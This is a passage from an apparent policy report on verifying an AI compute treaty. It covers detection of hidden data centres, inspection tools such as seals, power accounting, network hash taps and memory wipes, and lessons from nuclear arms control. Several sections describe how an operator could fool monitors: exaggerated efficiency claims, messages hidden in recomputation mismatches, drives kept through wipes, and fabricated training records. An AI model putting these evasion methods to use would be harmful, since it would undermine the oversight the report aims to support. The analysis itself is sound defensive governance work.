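Splitting the project over many sites partly reverses this. Somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each site, so Rahman expects whistleblowing to work better against a distributed network than against a single secure building. MIRI goes further in its announcement, claiming that a cheating state would need tens of thousands of sites and could not possibly keep everyone quiet. Rahman's table doesn't support that number, because even the 10^26 FLOP run uses fewer than 5,000 clusters, and a run at the treaty's limit uses two. Many of the technicians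 might also know very little, because someone repairing one 16-chip cluster would see what could be any small firm's server room.

Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly valuable against private groups but of low value against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. The American model for such programmes is the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export controls. A warehouse worker in California could claim a reward fairly safely, but an engineer at a Chinese military site would first have to get out of China, perhaps leaving family behind, and money wouldn't make up for that risk.

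Rahman thinks investigators would easily notice a private company in a market economy spending $441 million on undeclared hardware, even if it split the orders, because banks already look for payments split to avoid reporting rules. But a government can pay from a secret budget or take chips from companies that already own them. At the bottom of the range, $1.6 million buys about five eight-GPU servers at ordinary prices, and nobody would investigate an order of that size without another reason.

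Intelligence agencies may be able to find hidden sites much better than public methods can, by intercepting messages or recruiting officials. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the smallest site such agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. They did not estimate detection limits for signals intelligence or ground sensors, because a careful operator can suppress the signals that both rely on.

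### Combining methods

Several unreliable methods can be fairly good together. Suppose satellites miss 60% of hidden sites, electricity records miss 50% and human sources miss 70%. If the methods fail independently, the share that all three miss is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

Monitors would find 79% of the sites, although the best single method finds only half.

Shared blind spots make the true figure worse. A site underground with its own power supply is hard for satellites to see and doesn't appear in the utility's records. If it's also on a closed military base, few outsiders will ever hear of it. Suppose 30% of hidden sites are like this and escape all three methods. For the individual miss rates to stay at 60%, 50% and 70%, the methods must miss 43%, 29% and 57% of the remaining sites, which means that all three miss about 7% of them. The total is then

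0.30 + 0.70 × 0.07 = 0.35

so 35% of sites escape instead of 21%. If the overlap were complete, satellites and informants would find only sites that the electricity records had already revealed, and half would escape.

The difference between a 79% and a 65% chance of detection can decide whether monitoring deters a state from cheating. A state that expects to gain $30 billion from cheating and lose $40 billion if caught will hold back only if the chance of detection exceeds 75%.

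Monitors would therefore do better to add a method with different weaknesses than to improve one they already have. The seabed cluster is easiest to detect when ships are laying its cables, while a disguised factory may be easier to detect once it's running. Tracking cable ships and comparing factories' power use with their output would cover both cases.

### How much could a state hide in total?

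The most explicit estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. The group's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group's 80% confidence interval for what China could hide is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, so the 0.1% that people sometimes quote is the optimistic end of the range.

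The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out the plan's countermeasures competently. It counts what China could keep without the Americans obtaining unambiguous evidence, though they might still have strong suspicions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, summarises the reasoning. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to the rest. The post estimates that investigators could track 98.5% of chips, close to the pessimistic end of the group's range.

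The sales records are the weak part of this argument because they are less reliable for chips that have been diverted, as the alleged Supermicro scheme illustrates.

The blog post says the United States could be confident that inspectors had access to at least 98.5% of China's chips, but the group's range is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. If China has 10% of the world's computing power, 1.4% of the world total is 14% of China's.

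As a check against real smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The low end of its range, 290,000, is close to the amount that indictments and investigative reporting already point to. The Plan A percentages in the table are shares of the 200 million H100-equivalents projected in the scenario for the start of 2029.

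| Source | H100-equivalents | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 | A single hidden site that monitors can't rule out |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | Rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, based on untraced chips |
| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000–2.8 million | Chips that China could hide under Plan A in 2029 |

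The smuggled chips alone were about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the Plan A range. By 2029 the same chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's much larger total. So the plan's low percentages owe a lot to growth in the number of chips elsewhere, and a deal signed in 2026 would have started with a larger hidden share. (Beijing could choose to declare the smuggled chips, of course, since they broke American law and not necessarily a treaty.)

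One version of the scenario assumes a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could be split into five sites of 100,000 or fifty of 10,000. With chips like those in Google's newest Omaha building, the project would draw about 355 MW in total. If each of five sites had a 21% chance of escaping detection, and their chances were independent, the chance of all five escaping would be about 1 in 2,500. But the same government would build all five, probably in similar ways, so a method that misses one may miss the others. An informant or a supplier's invoice from one site could also expose the rest.

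The plan tolerates a hidden project of this size because monitored AI research would have about 200 times as much computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That lead doesn't help an agreement with a fixed limit, because a single cluster of half a million H100-equivalents could reach even the highest proposed limit in about two months.

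The decade also depends on keeping better algorithms away from the hidden project. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method from a monitored laboratory, the hidden chips could do more with the same power, and monitors would have no new shipment or building to find. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about the estimates.

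## How would inspectors check a declared data centre?

A government could hide AI chips in a data centre that it has declared, where large deliveries, waste heat and a steady electrical load look normal from outside. It could also declare every chip but use some for undisclosed work. To rule out both, inspectors would have to go inside, find out what hardware is there, keep track of it between visits and account for how the operator uses it.

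| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the plans with the building | No undeclared room holds a large cluster | A few servers in a storeroom | Ordinary surveying |
| Count and authenticate chips | The declared chips are present | What the chips are doing | Counting is possible now; chip security is too weak against a state |
| Seal racks and install cameras | Nobody has opened or removed hardware unnoticed | Data leaving by cable | Available, but guards are needed too |
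| Measure power | No large block of chip time is unexplained | Work hidden behind inefficient declared work | Meters exist; the analysis doesn't |
| Tap the network and recompute | Data that left came from declared work | Work whose results stay inside | Designs and separate components |
| Limit links between racks | Racks can't easily train one model together | Training within a rack or group | Minor changes to existing equipment |
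| Wipe memory | No undeclared work survives the wipe | Storage that inspectors don't know about | Early experiments |

Tools for checking hardware are much more mature than tools for checking how it is used. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in, but they expect most other methods to need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would first need special monitoring devices and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

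### Rooms, chips and seals

Inspectors would first measure the rooms and compare them with the building plans. They would then follow each large power feed, cooling pipe and network cable to its end, which is the stronger test because a hidden cluster needs all three. A thousand H100s with their network draw about 1.4 MW, too much for an operator to explain as lighting. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW and would fit in a storeroom, so the survey is a poor way to find the smallest clusters that MIRI's draft treaty would cover.

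Inspectors would see more if they visited during construction, before walls and floors cover the cables. Hidden network cables are the hardest to rule out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that an optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and could run inside almost any solid object. Later checks on network traffic work only if inspectors know every route by which data can leave, so a missed fibre would undermine them.

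Governments may accept this part of the inspection fairly readily. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns which chips less sensitive than how the owners use them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Inspectors with access to the site could count the chips using existing technology. Attestation, in which chips prove their identity cryptographically, would expose dummy chips, but it is less reliable when a state is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in finished chips. Replacing four million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

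Inspectors would therefore also physically examine a random sample. MIRI describes several levels of thoroughness. A quick look could cover most of the racks. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal an undeclared hard drive, and X-rays can show whether a component differs from its official design. To check the best hiding places, inspectors could dismantle a few components in a laboratory, which destroys the parts but puts no time limit on the examination.

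Inspectors would rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal might be a block of clear resin with reflective particles scattered through it. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they fit the seal, so anyone who breaks it would have to reproduce the exact position of every particle to hide the break.

Repairs make a broken seal weaker evidence of tampering. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 interruptions a day if it had the same rate per chip as Meta's Llama 3 training run. If one in ten required a technician to open a server, technicians would break about five seals a day for repairs. Inspectors would need camera footage and a repair record for each broken seal. They would also have to test the parts that technicians remove, because camera footage can't show whether a chip is faulty.

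In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future. Cankaya treats physical monitoring as a condition for everything else. This monitoring would include controlled access, unannounced inspections and perhaps guards of different backgrounds who watch one another.

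### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once inspectors know that a building contains 10,000 chips, they can ask how each chip was used over time, which Scher and Thiergart describe as compute accounting. The operator records the chips' work, and the inspectors check the record. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty proposals, needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or nearly 10% of the month's total. If inspectors could account for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% would still be enough for a forbidden run every two months. Under the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run using that 5% would take about 160 years. The accuracy inspectors need therefore depends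 heavily on the limit they are enforcing.

Inspectors could use power sensors to check a data centre without relying on the operator's records. Baker and colleagues list three signs of large undeclared workloads: the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than the declared work should need, or their detailed pattern of power use, heat and electromagnetic emissions doesn't match that work. The simplest lie would be to claim that thousands of busy chips are idle, and an ordinary power meter would be enough to detect it.

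An operator who exaggerates how much computing the declared work needs would be much harder to catch. Suppose the 10,000 chips achieve 44% of their peak speed, but the operator claims 40%. The difference equals the output of 1,000 H100s, enough for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. To notice, inspectors would need to know the highest efficiency achievable on that work, which Baker and colleagues count among the unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart also think a chip's work would be difficult to identify from its power use when a state is trying to mislead inspectors. Inspectors would find this easier if the operator gave them temporary access to its code, because they could then measure known tasks on the same machines.

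### Recording the network traffic

Network traffic reveals much more than power use does about what a cluster is doing, but it also contains the operator's secrets, so inspectors can't simply read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or invent other data that matches it.

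1. Inspectors fit a tap, a device that intercepts traffic, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The tap overwrites parts of the traffic where a sender could hide a message, such as unused fields, and releases the data on a fixed schedule so that the timing can't carry one either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the contents.
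4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. A separate machine hashes that data again and compares the results.
5. The machine then repeats the declared computation from the recorded inputs, to see whether it produces the recorded outputs.

The operator has to save everything without knowing which parts the inspectors will ask for. The inspectors choose those parts at random afterwards, so they need to recompute only a small share of the work.

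Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. An optical splitter, essentially a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. When the tap needs random numbers to overwrite a field, it combines numbers supplied by both sides, so neither can choose the result.

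A successful check shows that the data leaving the cluster came from the declared work, but an operator could still run undeclared work and keep the results inside. The tap also does little to stop hidden messages coming in, since customers' requests can contain almost anything.

An operator could also send out some information unnoticed. When an AI model answers a question, tiny rounding differences between calculations can change its choice of words, so inspectors who rerun the same calculation may get a different answer. If they tolerate small mismatches, the operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the worst case,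 in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Signalling through faked hardware failures could leak only about a kilobit a day.

If a data centre's calculations were exactly repeatable, inspectors could rerun them and reject any mismatch, provided the operator had recorded all the settings. Cankaya and colleagues note that identical hardware and software can already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software designed to do this in a commercial model.

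Inspectors would also need a rule for honest errors. In the system Cankaya describes, an operator who can't produce data matching a hash fails outright. If recomputing a task gives a different result, that only starts an investigation, because the cause may be a technical fault. Cankaya expects automated checks to cover millions of tasks a day. If one in a million failed because of an honest error, inspectors would face several false alarms daily.

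A matching result isn't complete proof either. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might use chips for something else instead of completing a training run, and fabricate a training record that passes a partial recomputation. Detecting such records requires further tests.

The storage cost looks manageable. In the 200,000-chip example, the formatting around each token adds about 200 bytes, so the operator would need to store about 7 million gigabytes a day before compression. At an assumed $15 per thousand gigabytes, a year's storage would cost about $38 million, or 0.5% of the price of the servers, at $37,500 a chip.

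Nobody has shown that the complete device works. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that full speed, and the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. That estimate does not include the work of making the device secure against a hostile state.

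### Limiting links and wiping memory

Taps at the edge of a cluster don't monitor its internal traffic, so thousands of chips could still work together on something undeclared. Inspectors could also tap the internal links, but these carry far more data and are sensitive to delay. Limiting the speed of the links is simpler. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the large updates that training requires. They think this needs physical monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code.

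The limit would have to be strict, because low-communication training methods compress those updates. Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second. A full update for a trillion-parameter model, at four bytes per parameter, would take more than four days to send. Compressed 150-fold, it would take about 44 minutes. Groups that trained separately for an hour between exchanges could tolerate that delay, although their copies of the model would diverge.

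A single group of chips can also exceed a low compute limit. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would complete 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The method also suits only sites that have declared no large training runs, because such runs need fast links.

Completely wiping the chips' memory at regular intervals would stop undeclared work from accumulating over those months. The operator would prove each wipe by filling the memory with data that the inspectors can check, then reload only declared software and models.

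Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an early test of this idea. The inspectors send the machine a short random number, which it uses to calculate enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random memory locations and allow one millisecond for each answer. A machine that hadn't stored a value would need at least 65,536 calculations to recreate it, but the processor in the test could do only about 40,900 in that time. If a machine kept 1% of its memory for something else, about 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

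The headline time of about 24 hours is an estimate, not a measured time for wiping a rack, so press and forum summaries of such tests can easily mislead. Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte drive, which took about 95 minutes because the drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. It then scaled that result up to the 15 terabytes in a system built around Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the drive's advertised speed, filling 15 terabytes would take about an hour, and writing to several drives at once could shorten that further. Excluding the disks, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes, a figure also scaled up from smaller tests.

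A second-hand account also says the test leaves more than 100 terabytes unwiped. In its corrected report, Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte in total to be unwipeable, after further work to shrink the software that must stay in memory during the wipe. The larger figure may refer to disks that the quicker method skips, since the report says a whole rack has about 500 terabytes of memory to fill.

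These times determine how often wiping would be practical. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the cluster's working time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. The operator has to wipe all the devices at the same time, including network switches, which also have memory. Otherwise, it could move data from one device to another and back. An undeclared drive would also let the operator keep data through the wipe, so the physical inspection has to come first.

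Limits on link speed make wiping more effective. At 10 megabytes a second, a group would need about 28 hours to reload a secret trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, so a daily wipe would erase the model before it finished loading. A 70-billion-parameter model would load in about two hours, leaving most of the day for undeclared work.

### Would inspection expose the operator's secrets?

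Counting chips reveals little that a rival could use. But recomputing the chips' work requires the model's weights (its parameters), the operator's software and customers' requests, which a government might reasonably refuse to show a rival. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political challenge for some agreements.

Cankaya proposes keeping the data in the building. Each side supplies its own machine for a sealed checking room inside the operator's site. Both machines run the same check on the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match. The inspectors learn whether the sample passed and, if it failed, which hashes to investigate.

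The operator still has to worry that the inspectors' machine contains a hidden transmitter. MIRI argues that nobody needs to block such leaks completely if they are slow enough. Its proposal combines metal enclosures, filters on power cables, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second. It was designed to stop an operator from secretly communicating with its own chips, but the same barriers would slow a leak to the inspectors. At 1 kilobit a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take

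10^12 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years.

Even if the model were compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the wait would be more than a century. MIRI expects the materials to cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The leak rate and the cost are both one researcher's expectations after a three-week study, and they assume a guarded site.

A model is so large that a slow leak would take a long time to expose it, but many valuable secrets are much smaller. The sizes below are rough assumptions, except for the last row.

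| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |
| A one-page description of a training method | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
| A thousand lines of code | 320,000 bits | 5 minutes |
| A customer's 100-page document | 2.4 million bits | 40 minutes |
| A trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion bits | 250 years |

A better algorithm may be worth more to a rival than the model it produced, because the rival can use it to train many models. The leak-rate argument therefore applies to concerns about losing weights, but not ideas or customers' data.

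Restricting what the checking room may send out helps protect these shorter secrets. The operator can run the same check and predict the correct verdict, so a machine rigged to leak data through its verdicts can do so only by giving wrong ones, each of which carries one bit. Cankaya would set a maximum number of wrong verdicts, above which both sides would investigate. This covers only the official output, so a hidden transmitter that stayed within MIRI's limit of a few kilobits a second could still send the one-page description in under half a minute.

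Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the checking room. These cryptographic methods prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, and Cankaya would switch to them if they become practical for AI. Until then, an operator could ask inspectors to exempt its most secret projects from recomputation, but the exemption would give it an obvious place to hide undeclared work.

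## Why do movable chips and fixed data centres need different monitoring?

Inspectors who return to a data centre after a year will find the building in the same place, but the chips they counted may have been moved. Monitors therefore have to locate the site only once, but they have to identify the chips again at every visit.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 chips at each of ten sites but has secretly sent one site's chips elsewhere. If inspectors visit the sites one at a time and only count chips, they could still find 1,000 at every site, because the state can refill the empty site from one they have already checked. If they also record each chip's identity, they will find the same 1,000 chips twice.

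| | AI chip | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A serial number and a secret key; otherwise like every chip of its model | Its coordinates |
| Number worldwide | Tens of millions | Roughly 335–1,325 of 10 MW or more in 2023 |
| Mobility | Fits in hand luggage | None, though its contents can leave |
| Outside signature | None | Cooling equipment, generators, a substation and a steady electrical load |
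| Time to relocate | Hours or days | 18–30 months for a new building |
| Cost to the monitor of missing one | Almost nothing | Possibly the whole violation |

A registry with correct records for 99.9% of 50 million chips has incorrect records for 50,000, enough for five clusters of 10,000. A search that finds 99.9% of 1,000 large sites misses one. People monitoring chips can therefore ignore single errors as long as the total stays small, but people monitoring sites need to account for every building.

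### Silos and mobile missiles

Nuclear arms control had the same problem with missiles. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examines which nuclear verification methods would carry over to AI chips and is cautiously optimistic.

A missile silo is a concrete shaft in the ground, so satellites can photograph its construction and analysts can count it from then on. The first US–Soviet limits, the SALT I agreements of 1972, relied only on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. The Soviet side had rejected inspections because it feared spying.

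Mobile missiles travel by road or rail, and later treaties treated them differently. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* text, a new silo counted towards the limits when builders finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. A missile counted when it first left the factory. Each side could have up to 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, but only 1,100 of those on mobile land-based ones, which also limited the damage from a miscount.

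Each missile silo in service counted as holding one missile, so nobody had to look inside. A similar rule could count a data centre as full once it had power and cooling. A site with 100 MW of IT power would then count as the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s, or 140,000 if monitors assumed chips as efficient as those in Google's newest working building in Omaha. Owners of half-empty buildings would object, but the rule would avoid a long argument about how many chips were inside.

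### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, about 2,700 in total, within three years.

Destroying the known missiles would have achieved little if a factory had kept making new ones. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, a banned mobile missile, at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant still made the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile whose first stage looked similar from outside. Satellite images couldn't show which missile was in a closed canister.

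The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk and watch the plant's gate and perimeter around the clock for between three and 13 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors didn't enter the factory. A fence and sensors ensured that anything big enough to hold a banned missile left through a monitored gate, where the inspectors measured it. If its size didn't show whether it held a banned missile, they could X-ray it. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, confirmed that the missiles leaving were SS-25s, according to *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024).

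The nearest counterpart is the gate of a chip factory or packaging plant, where Baker suggests continuous monitoring. The method works less well for chips because it depends on the monitored item being large. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, so inspectors could ignore cars and lunch boxes, but a lunch box can hold several AI processors. Inspectors at a chip plant would have to rely mainly on counting wafers, finished chips and scrap, and use gate monitoring as a second check.

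New START, the 2010 successor to START I, dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Most of the important missiles had left their factories long before inspectors arrived. That objection is weaker for chips, because most of the AI computing power that will exist in 2029 hasn't been made yet, and nearly all of it will pass through a few plants.

### Identifiers, permitted places and notice of movement

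The U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* to START I distinguishes between fixed and movable weapons. When a country reported a change to its forces, it gave geographic coordinates for a silo. For a mobile missile, it also had to supply data from the missile's unique identifier, which was meant to be hard to counterfeit quickly. The equivalent identifier for a chip is its secret key.

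START I also restricted where mobile missiles could be. Road-mobile launchers had to stay in bases of at most 5 square kilometres, except for specified kinds of movement. Routine movements had to stay within a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. The treaties also required some displays for satellites, such as opening the roofs of missile shelters, and prohibited putting nets over mobile missiles.

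Baker sketches a similar rule that would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Any chip found elsewhere would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove who had diverted it. But someone would first have to find the chip, and a satellite that might spot a missile launcher outside its permitted area can't spot a chip.

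Monitors would know where to look next if each chip transfer were recorded in the registry beforehand or soon afterwards. Baker also suggests putting cameras and GPS on the vehicles that carry the chips, and requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. The holding period comes from nuclear inspections, where some plants must report a delivery and leave it untouched for a set time.

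Requiring chips to stay at a site for a minimum holding period reduces the risk that they leave before inspectors see them. If inspectors arrive at random, on average once every 60 days, they have only a 3% chance of seeing a shipment that stays two days. If it has to stay for 30 days, their chance rises to 39%. Honest companies would lose little, because they rarely install servers for less than a month.

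### What the missile inspections caught

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) carried out about 850 inspections under the INF Treaty between 1988 and 2001, according to Glaser. Across INF, START I and New START, Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, about five years after Russia had begun the work. In 2019, American officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States withdrew and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

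Inspections under the treaty had ended more than a decade before the accusation, so the case shows nothing about how well gate monitoring works. It does show that monitors may detect a movable weapon by observing what its owner has to do with it. Russia had to flight-test the missile, and American sensors could observe the tests. Chips don't have to be tested in the open, so the nearest equivalent is the power and cooling that a large cluster needs when it runs.

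### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. Each country declares its nuclear facilities, and each facility keeps accounts, which inspectors compare with their own measurements:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

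Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but measures 247 kg. The 3 kg difference doesn't prove theft, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. If the measurements have a combined uncertainty of 4 kg, a difference of 3 kg is normal, and a result of exactly zero every year would look made up. Inspectors worry more about differences that are repeatedly in the same direction.

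The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. At a plant ten times as large, with the same percentage accuracy, it is 40 kg. The agency assumes that a bomb needs 8 kg of plutonium (critics think less is enough), so the normal error could hide enough plutonium for five bombs. This is one reason inspectors use seals and cameras as well as the accounts.

Chips are easier in this respect because inspectors count them instead of weighing them. They are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which the IAEA tracks by serial number, than like plutonium powder. Imprecise measurement would not explain a shortage of 50 chips, although bad paperwork might. Only the chip factory resembles a plutonium plant, because the number of working chips from each wafer varies.

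The IAEA's timetable is also worth copying. It inspects material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. For chips, the equivalent of that conversion time is the length of a forbidden training run. Ten thousand H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP, the lowest training limit in the treaty proposals, in about three days, so even monthly inspections would come too late. The same chips would need about eight years to reach the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, so yearly inspections would be enough.

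### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Accounting has worked well at declared nuclear sites. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the IAEA's standard agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those agreements, which weren't designed to find them. Some of Iraq's secret work happened in buildings next to declared ones.

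An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Natanz, Iran's first large uranium enrichment plant, in 2002. Baker is persuaded by the argument that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Iran itself disclosed Fordow, a smaller plant under a mountain, in 2009, reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence knew about it. Western governments announced shortly afterwards that they had found the plant.

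Routine accounting revealed neither site. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq was different because its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War had given inspectors special powers. Monitors looking for hidden data centres will probably need tips too, since neither a perfect registry of new chips nor flawless inspections of declared sites would lead them to an undeclared building.

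After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, including the right to take samples at almost any location. The protocol has no known failures, but this is weak evidence that it works, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while the protocol applied there. The evaluation process is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

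Enrichment plants also leave better evidence than data centres do. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for uranium particles, and they found man-made particles at three suspected Iranian sites. Chips leave no such trace, so the notice period matters more. Inspectors often give 24 hours' notice, which is too short to clean an enrichment plant thoroughly but long enough to move 13 servers out of a storeroom. A large data centre would still have its transformers and chillers, which would show that computers had been there but not which ones.

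### Three inspections or seven

States that agree some inspections are necessary may still disagree on how many. In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

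An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a quota of three inspections a year and a quota of seven. Suppose 100 unclear tremors occur each year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 3% chance of finding it and seven have a 7% chance, neither of which would deter anybody. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 27% and 53%. The higher quota would have helped against a series of tests, but neither government could calculate how much risk to accept, and Daley regards both quotas as political judgements.

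Treaty monitors looking for data centres would face the same dispute over challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A small quota of inspections is nearly useless against small clusters that can be moved, but it can still be useful against large fixed sites if satellites and informants narrow the list first, because the building will still be there when inspectors arrive.

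Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use may also show a rival how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, so the country restricts access. The rival then becomes more suspicious and demands more intrusive checks. He suggests joint technical testing before negotiating positions harden, as scientists did for the later test-ban treaty, but that work took two decades, which is far too long for AI. His argument is plausible, though he admits that nobody knows whether monitors can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when a state is trying to defeat the monitoring.

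### Where the comparison fails

The number of large data centres is manageable by nuclear standards. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. There are too many chips to be manageable by the same standards. A chip registry would have tens of millions of entries, whereas START I allowed each side 1,600 missile launchers and bombers.

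Baker argued in 2023 that random sampling would solve this, but he assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. On that assumption, he estimated that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, even if the world had 2.5 billion of them. The IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items a year. However, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1,000 H100s for a month. By Baker's formula, inspectors would need about 1.4 million checks a year, ten times the IAEA's load, to have a 90% chance of detecting that 1,000 chips were missing from a stock of 50 million.

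Human inspectors couldn't do that at reasonable cost, but many of the chips could prove their own identity by signing a random number sent by a server, which missiles can't do. A server could challenge 1.4 million connected chips this way in a day. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sees a further advantage over older arms control in that both sides can examine the checking software in advance, whereas nobody can control what a human inspector remembers. He cites a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data. The demonstration didn't test whether anyone could find a missing chip, and Harack doubts that current security features would withstand a serious attack by a major power.

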